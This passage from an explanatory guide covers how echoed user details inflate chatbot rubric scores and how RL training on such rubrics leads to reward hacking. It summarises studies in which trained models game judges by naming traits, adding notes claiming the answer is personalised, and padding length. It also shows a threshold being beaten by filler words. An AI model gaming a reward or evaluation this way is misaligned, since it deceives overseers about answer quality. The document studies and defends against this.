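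Asking the LLM for exact phrases is safer than asking it to rewrite the response in one step, because an LLM that rewrites freely may also improve the advice.

Suppose the judge gives B 4 out of 5 for specificity, but only 2 after the LLM deletes its opening sentence. Restatement then added two points to B's score. C should keep its score when the LLM deletes its three inputs, which leaves something like D, and D has nothing to delete. If the score for C or D drops sharply, the LLM has probably mistaken the £1,800 result for a repeated figure and deleted it too. The LLM can also make the opposite mistake and leave a paraphrase in place. Running the contrast sets through the process will show how often each mistake happens.

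The test takes four calls per response (marking, repairing and scoring twice). If the judge's score for the same text varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a one-point drop for a single response could easily be chance. Averaging over 100 responses reduces the standard error to 0.07, which is precise enough to compare two chatbots. Removing the restatement also shortens the response, so the team should compare the average drop with the effect of deleting a similar amount of filler.

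The automated test also has the weaknesses of the manual one. For example, it would delete all three of Tom's dates. A team should therefore treat its result for an individual response as a reason to read that response, not as a score.

### Automating the swap test

The swap test is the most informative of these checks, because it observes whether the advice changes. It is also the most expensive. The automated version has five steps:

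1. Choose a detail that ought to matter and write down the expected change in the advice.
2. Make a second message that differs only in that detail.
3. Send each message to the chatbot several times, in new conversations.
4. Have an LLM sort every answer into a fixed list of recommendations, without seeing the message. For Priya, the list could be "pay in full", "pay part", "keep the savings" and "no clear recommendation".
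5. Compare the recommendations for the two messages.

The fixed list matters because two answers will nearly always differ in wording. It also stops the repeated detail from counting as a change. If B's "£6,000" becomes "£3,000" and the advice stays the same, both answers go in the same category.

The repeated runs matter because a chatbot can change its recommendation even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose two chatbots always recommend either paying in full or paying part. The first recommends paying in full 90% of the time when Priya has £6,000 and 10% of the time when she has £3,000. The second ignores her savings and recommends paying in full 60% of the time in both cases. The table shows how often two randomly chosen answers would disagree.

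| Chatbot | Answers to different messages | Answers to the same message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her savings | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| Ignores her savings | 48% | 48% | 0 points |

A team that ran each message only once would see the second chatbot's recommendation change nearly half the time and might well conclude that it was engaging with the user's details. Subtracting the rate at which answers to the same message disagree corrects this error.

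Ten runs per message are enough to recognise the first chatbot but not to detect subtle effects. If a chatbot recommends paying in full about half the time, the difference between two groups of ten answers has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so only a difference of roughly 44 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Testing just one detail per question, with 40 questions, two messages each and ten runs per message, requires 800 answers and 800 calls to sort them.

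The swap test also differs slightly from the other checks because it measures how the chatbot behaves across many answers, whereas a rubric scores a particular response. An LLM can instead check a single response against the altered message, but it can mistake generic advice for engagement, as a person can.

Advice can change in the wrong direction. A chatbot that recommended full payment only when Priya couldn't afford it would show the same 64-point difference as the first chatbot, so the team should write down the expected direction beforehand. It should also test changes that ought to make no difference, such as raising her savings to £7,000 or changing her name.

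### Combining the checks with a judge

The checks that take little compute are best used to choose which responses to examine more closely. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 responses are echoes, and a limit on word overlap flags 70% of the echoes and 20% of the others. It would flag 140 echoes and 160 responses that aren't echoes. If the team deducted points automatically, most of the penalized responses wouldn't be echoes, and many of those would probably be calculations like C. If the team instead runs the deletion test on the 300 flagged responses, it needs 1,200 calls, compared with 4,000 for testing all 1,000.

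The limit would also miss 60 echoes among the 700 unflagged responses. The team can estimate this number by checking a random sample of those responses. A sample of 100 would contain about nine echoes, and reading them would probably show that they paraphrase the user's details.

The judge should still decide the score. Giving it the stripped response is more useful than telling it that the original has 44% overlap. The overlap figure is unlikely to help because it doesn't distinguish an echo from a calculation, and it might lead the judge to mark down both. If the original passes the specificity criterion and the stripped version fails, a person should read both, because either the judge rewarded an echo or the stripping removed something important. The swap test can run separately on a small set of questions each time the chatbot changes.

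The team needs to compare any check with people's verdicts before relying on it, but correlation, the usual way to do this, can mislead. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared automatic metrics with two people's ratings on 96 questions about a telecoms business. One metric was meant to measure only how well the system retrieved documents, yet its correlation with the ratings of the final answers was close to 0.7. Brabant thinks it was partly picking up something else, such as the difficulty of each question. A metric that measured only difficulty would correlate with the ratings, because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same score.

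Checks for echoing could fail in the same way. If people who write long, detailed messages tend to get better answers, a check that measures message length will seem to measure specificity. Brabant's remedy is to include at least two systems, so that each question has different answers. Sets like Priya's four responses already have several answers to the same question. The useful result is how often the check ranks C and D above A and B, not its correlation with ratings across questions.

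### Why a published threshold would be gamed

Suppose a team announces that responses with more than 40% overlap will fail. B, at 44%, can get under the limit by adding "It is worth taking some time over this." None of those eight words occur in Priya's message, so the overlap falls to 28 out of 71, or 39%. The response now passes, though it is no better. Paraphrasing her details would also work, and would lower the overlap further.

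Minimum scores are even easier to meet. Requiring high pJSD or answer relevancy encourages responses to open with a summary of the user's message. The threshold also may not transfer to another team, because the Ragas scores at Ericsson depended heavily on the underlying models.

Keeping the number secret helps only a little, because choosing a chatbot's instructions by their failure rate can still favour padded or paraphrased echoes. Training a model against the check creates much stronger pressure towards them. The swap test is harder to satisfy by accident, especially if the team keeps changing which details the test alters. But a chatbot could pass a badly designed version by changing its advice whenever a figure changed. The £7,000 message would expose this.

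At least one check should therefore not be used to choose prompts, responses or models. If the overlap figures improve from one version to the next but the chatbot's advice still doesn't change when Priya's savings are halved, the team has probably selected for restatements that the overlap check misses.

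## What happens when a model is trained on the criterion

Developers often train models on rubric scores through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over hundreds of rounds, a small scoring error can make the model habitually write the kind of response the error rewards.

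Training can only reinforce what a model already writes at least occasionally. Models reuse what they have been told about a user even without being rewarded for it, so echoing easily meets that condition.

### Echoing before any reward

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant leaves out a stored preference when it should. In one case, the assistant's memory recorded that the user likes a lively home and often organises small reunions, and the user asked for Valentine's Day gift ideas for a moody cat. The researchers measured how likely the model was to write words from the memory that had nothing to do with the cat, such as "reunion" and "lively". The probabilities of these words were close to zero without the memory but rose sharply with it, and the response shifted towards a party.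 Feng and colleagues attribute this to attraction bias, a tendency to reuse words and style already in the context.

A single case can't show how common this is, but the benchmark's wider results suggest the same pattern. The table shows how often models ignored a preference when they should have, as judged by an LLM from their responses.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to check whether the preference is relevant | Told to reason step by step |
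|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 38% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 8% | 0% |

Telling the models to check for relevance barely helped, and asking them to reason first made the results worse, perhaps because the reasoning added more text about the preference to the context. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The table supports this, but when the models only had to classify a preference as relevant or not, the small Qwen model was the worst at ignoring irrelevant ones (6%).

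These figures cover any use of an irrelevant preference, including advice that wrongly depends on it, so they overstate how often models merely repeat one. They still suggest that models mention irrelevant preferences often enough for a reward for mentions to reinforce the behavior.

### How a small reward becomes a habit

Many rubric-based training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage:

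advantage = (response's score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to Priya with identical advice, and two of them open with a list of her details. The judge shows the echo effect from the earlier worked example, so it scores the two echoing responses 3.4 and the other six 3.0. The scores have a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the echoing responses get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6.

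If the judge had added 4 points for the echo instead of 0.4, the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Even an echo effect of 0.4 therefore determines the whole update when the responses are otherwise alike. The echo matters less when the advice varies too. If other differences give the scores a standard deviation of 1.0, an echo raises a response's advantage by about 0.4.

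### The hotel-restaurant answer

*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct example of training that produced echoing. The researchers trained small Qwen models to answer questions using a profile of the user. At first they used a conventional reward model, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and outputs a single number. The model trained with it learned to name the user's traits and to append a short note on how personal the answer was. The note raised the reward substantially but did little to improve the answer.

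An answer to a user called Xiaoling shows both habits. She asked which hotel restaurants had a tech atmosphere and healthy light meals during a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer opens with her name and her job in research and development. It mentions that she drives a Tesla Model Y, and compares the decor of a Japanese restaurant to the precision of the servo motors she works on. It ends with a note that it "fully takes into account" her background, diet and other preferences.

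The answer engages with her liking for salads by recommending a restaurant with a salad bar. It only echoes the Tesla and the servo motors, since removing them would leave the recommendations unchanged. It also mentions that she prefers to stay within 500 metres of the convention centre, then recommends a restaurant in the Pudong Shangri-La, nearly 20 kilometres away. A judge that counted mentions would give the answer credit for including this preference, even though the recommendation contradicts it.

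### A reward model that writes a critique first

Zhu and colleagues then trained a different reward model, which writes a critique before scoring a response for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. In their full method, Critique-Post-Edit, the model being trained reads the critique, rewrites its response, and learns from both versions.

The critique of the answer to Xiaoling objected to the use of her name, the irrelevant details, the forced metaphor and the closing note. The rewritten answer uses her details tacitly, suggesting two restaurants near the exhibition with salads, good coffee and late-night snacks, without mentioning her name, job or car. Tacit use doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The answer says a hotel five minutes' walk from the exhibition hall has a view of the Huangpu River, but the river is more than ten kilometres from the hall.

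The researchers trained a 7B model in three ways to separate the effects of the reward model from those of the editing. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4o's on 300 questions from PersonaFeedback, the benchmark of invented users. The win rates are statistically adjusted for length.

| Training method | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 51.78% | 995 |
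| Reward model that writes a critique first | 59.50% | 409 |
| The same, with edited responses added | 64.07% | 447 |

With 300 questions, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points, so the gain of 4.6 points from editing could be due to chance. Training on a random half of the edited responses gave the 64.07%, while training on the half with the highest rewards gave 56.98%. Zhu and colleagues think the lower-scoring edits were useful as negative examples.

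The improvement from the second reward model can't all come from writing a critique first, because its instructions also list specific deductions. The final score gives personalisation a weight of 0.40, helpfulness 0.35 and naturalness 0.25, so some deductions cost much more than others:

| Fault | Deduction | Cost in the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the user by full name | 1 from naturalness | 0.25 |
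| Adding a note to raise the score | 2 from naturalness | 0.50 |
| Listing details rigidly or forcing a metaphor | 2 from personalisation | 0.80 |
| Piling up irrelevant details | 3 from personalisation | 1.20 |
| Each 100 tokens over the recommended length, for a simple question | 1 each from helpfulness and naturalness | 0.60 |

A 995-token answer to a simple question would lose 3.0 points for being more than 500 tokens over the recommended maximum of 400, compared with 2.75 points for the other four faults combined. So the fall in average length from 995 to 409 tokens is unsurprising. The researchers didn't count echoes separately, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from less echoing and how much from shorter answers.

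Ordinary testing would not have revealed which reward model was safer to train on. At 14B, the conventional model chose the better of two existing responses in PersonaFeedback 78.7% of the time, and the critique-writing model did so 80.6% of the time. At 7B, the conventional model was marginally ahead (77.6% to 77.5%). Few of the worse responses in that benchmark are echoes, so a reward model can score well without learning to reject the echoes that training then produces.

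### A stricter judge is not enough

Research from 2026 on rubric-based training applies to echoing only by analogy. It mostly uses medical and scientific questions, and the models learned to add facts, terms and headings rather than repeat user details. The analogy is still fairly close, because many rubrics reward both kinds of addition with criteria that require the response to mention something.

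In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such training can go wrong. The judge may misapply the rubric, or it may apply the rubric correctly and still reward a worse response. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had three frontier models check the judge's verdicts.

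Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three frontier models rejected. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. For 21.1% of the wrongly credited criteria, the judge accepted a response that was merely on the right topic. In Priya's case, that would mean passing B on "works out what would be left for emergencies" because B mentions an emergency fund.

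The second problem remained even with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare responses from the medical model trained with this judge to those from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the untrained model for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

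The rubrics may explain this. About 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on criteria that penalise undesirable content or require the judge to check that a claim is true. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while the share of the second kind they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation, but it is still a good reason to expect problems with draft 1, "The response refers to the user's details", even with a judge that makes no mistakes.

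### When easy points make up for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same kind of reversal but attributes it to the way rubrics add up their criteria, which lets credit for a reminder to drink water offset a wrong decision.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness was its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. An LLM judge applied both sets of criteria. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

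They also edited the untrained model's answers to see what raised the reward. This part of the study comes closest to testing for echoing.

| Edit to the answer | Change with criteria added up | Change with the same criteria grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

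A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, and only the 7.3-point increase is clearly larger than that. Naming a recognisable item raised the reward, and removing the main advice barely lowered it. The items were medical rather than details about a user, so the 7.3 points don't estimate how much echoing user details would raise the reward.

When criteria are grouped, a response earns credit only if it meets all of them. Training on grouped criteria with the wording unchanged gave an appropriateness score of 34.9. ProRubric, the paper's full method, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause that cancels the group's credit for a failure such as delaying urgent care. Training with it gave 36.8, with coverage of 35.0. Both appropriateness scores are much better than 26.0 but well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model scored higher partly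 because its answers were conservative and left out much of what the detailed criteria required.

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. Giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for one score raised it to 36.7, as much as ProRubric did. Collecting separate verdicts and adding them up in code, as advised earlier, makes a score easier to inspect, but it can be the worse choice for a training reward. After training on added-up criteria, appropriateness fell in science and dialogue too, but it rose by 16 points in writing.

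For a specificity criterion, it matters what gets grouped. If the earlier four-item rubric adds up its items, a model that goes from naming details in 20% of its responses to naming them in every response raises its average score by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.

If the rubric groups the naming item with the substance item, a response earns their combined 0.50 only when it meets both. Suppose the model draws something from the details 10% of the time, independently of whether it names them. Its gain from naming them is 0.8 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.04. At 90%, the gain is 0.36, which is more than under addition. Grouping therefore discourages empty mentions while the model is weak but makes mentions compulsory once it is good. D would lose the credit for both items. Leaving out the naming item is again simpler, and the team can group the substance item with one that checks whether the inference is correct.

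### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the rubric's wording but remove a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. They score all responses to that prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps when that criterion is missing.

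Qwen3 models were trained on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from a different developer, both scored the models' answers to questions from a separate benchmark. In the 8B medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the training judge had only been more lenient by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

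The table shows the 8B models' average scores from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600, with the peak score in brackets.

| Criteria removed | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% (31.2%) | 50.4% (67.5%) |
| About 30% | 29.2% (30.9%) | 56.8% (69.4%) |
| About 50% | 30.1% (31.5%) | 57.4% (69.8%) |

Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the peak, so stopping training at the right time would have achieved most of the benefit. It also wasn't reliable at every model size, since removing half the criteria made no difference to the 1.7B medical model's average.

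Yang and colleagues did not measure echoing, and dropout would probably help less with a short specificity rubric. The method always keeps at least three criteria, so a rubric with four items can lose only one at a time. The specificity criterion would still reward echoing whenever it remained. According to their analysis, dropout leaves the average direction of training much the same and mainly adds noise to rewards that depend on a single criterion.

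Overlapping criteria weaken dropout further. B's opening might earn credit both for specificity and for acknowledging the user. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues' variant, Block Dropout, removes similar criteria together, which would raise the chance of removing both to 50%. It improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects. For echoing, though, a team would do better to fix the criterion's wording before training, because dropout makes a bad criterion a less reliable source of reward but doesn't make it reward the right thing.

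### Monitoring a training run

Developers still need to watch what the model learns when they use any of these methods. The following procedure combines the methods' measurements with the earlier tests for echoing. It needs about 300 questions held out from training, each with its own criterion stating what a good answer should conclude from the user's details.

1. Before training, run the matched-pair test on the training judge and record how the untrained model performs on every measure below.
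2. Every 20 to 25 steps, have the model answer the 300 questions.
3. Record the mention rate, which is the average share of the user's details that a response names.
4. Record how many responses pass the specificity criterion according to the training judge.
5. Remove the repeated details from each response, as in the automated deletion test, and have the training judge score it again.
6. Have a stronger judge from another developer apply the question-specific criteria. This is the held-out measure of substance.
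7. Show judges each response beside the untrained model's answer, without any rubric, and ask which is better.

Step 5 can show how much of a score comes from words that contribute nothing. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did something similar with claims that a response meets the rubric. They flagged such claims in 75.2% of one model's responses. Regrading without credit for them cut the model's score from 0.830 to 0.404.

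Step 7 needs at least two judges because their preferences can differ widely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model's science answers in 1.2% of pairs and another preferred them in 90.3%. Judges without a rubric may also favor echoed details, so the team should test them on some matched pairs and have people judge a sample of the responses.

Here is how an imaginary run might look:

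| Training step | Mention rate | Passes, training judge | Passes after removing repetition | Passes, held-out substance | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 36% | 35% | – |
| 100 | 28% | 55% | 48% | 46% | 58% |
| 200 | 45% | 68% | 50% | 48% | 54% |
| 300 | 70% | 81% | 47% | 43% | 41% |

The model really improves up to step 100. Between steps 100 and 200, the training judge's pass rate rises by 13 points, but only 2 of those points remain after repeated details are removed. By step 300, the training score is at its highest, but every measure of quality is falling.

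The mention rate is useful only when read with the other columns. Response C names three of Priya's eight details (38%) and uses all three, so a model that learned to write like C would raise the mention rate while making use of the details it names. A falling rate is a bad sign if substance falls too, because the model may be avoiding user details altogether and becoming more like Response A.

With 300 questions, each pass rate has a standard error of almost 3 points, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of up to about 4. The fall in substance from 48% to 43% could therefore be chance. The 41% preference rate is harder to attribute to chance because it is about three standard errors below 50%. A sensible rule is to stop training when the training score has risen for three checkpoints in a row without any gain in substance, or sooner if the judges without a rubric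 clearly prefer the untrained model.

The team should then return to an earlier checkpoint. Steps 100 and 200 are indistinguishable on substance, but step 100 is the better choice because its responses repeat less. The team should compute the final score on a new set of questions, since the best of many checkpoints will rank first partly by luck.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as training teaches the model to meet the rubric's criteria. In their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked. This sign may be less reliable for echoing, because if a model that sees the specificity criterion responds by listing user details, the gap will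 also shrink as it learns to list them without seeing the criterion.

The right revision depends on which measurements disagree, so the team should have the stronger judge apply the specificity criterion to the same responses.

| Finding | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge passes echoes and the stronger judge rejects them | The training judge misapplies the criterion | Use a better judge or add contrast examples |
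| Both judges pass echoes | The criterion rewards mentions | Reword it |
| Both judges reject echoes, but the total score still rises with the mention rate | Another item, such as warmth, rewards them | Reword that item or change how the items combine |
| The specificity and substance scores rise, but judges without a rubric prefer the untrained model | The rubric leaves out something important, such as accuracy or brevity | Add the missing criterion |

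After repairing the criterion, the team should restart from a checkpoint that doesn't echo habitually, because withholding credit for echoing can prevent the habit but is much less effective at removing it. Suppose all eight of the model's responses to Priya begin with her details, and the new criterion gives no credit for this. The opening doesn't change any response's score relative to the others, so GRPO doesn't train the model to drop it.
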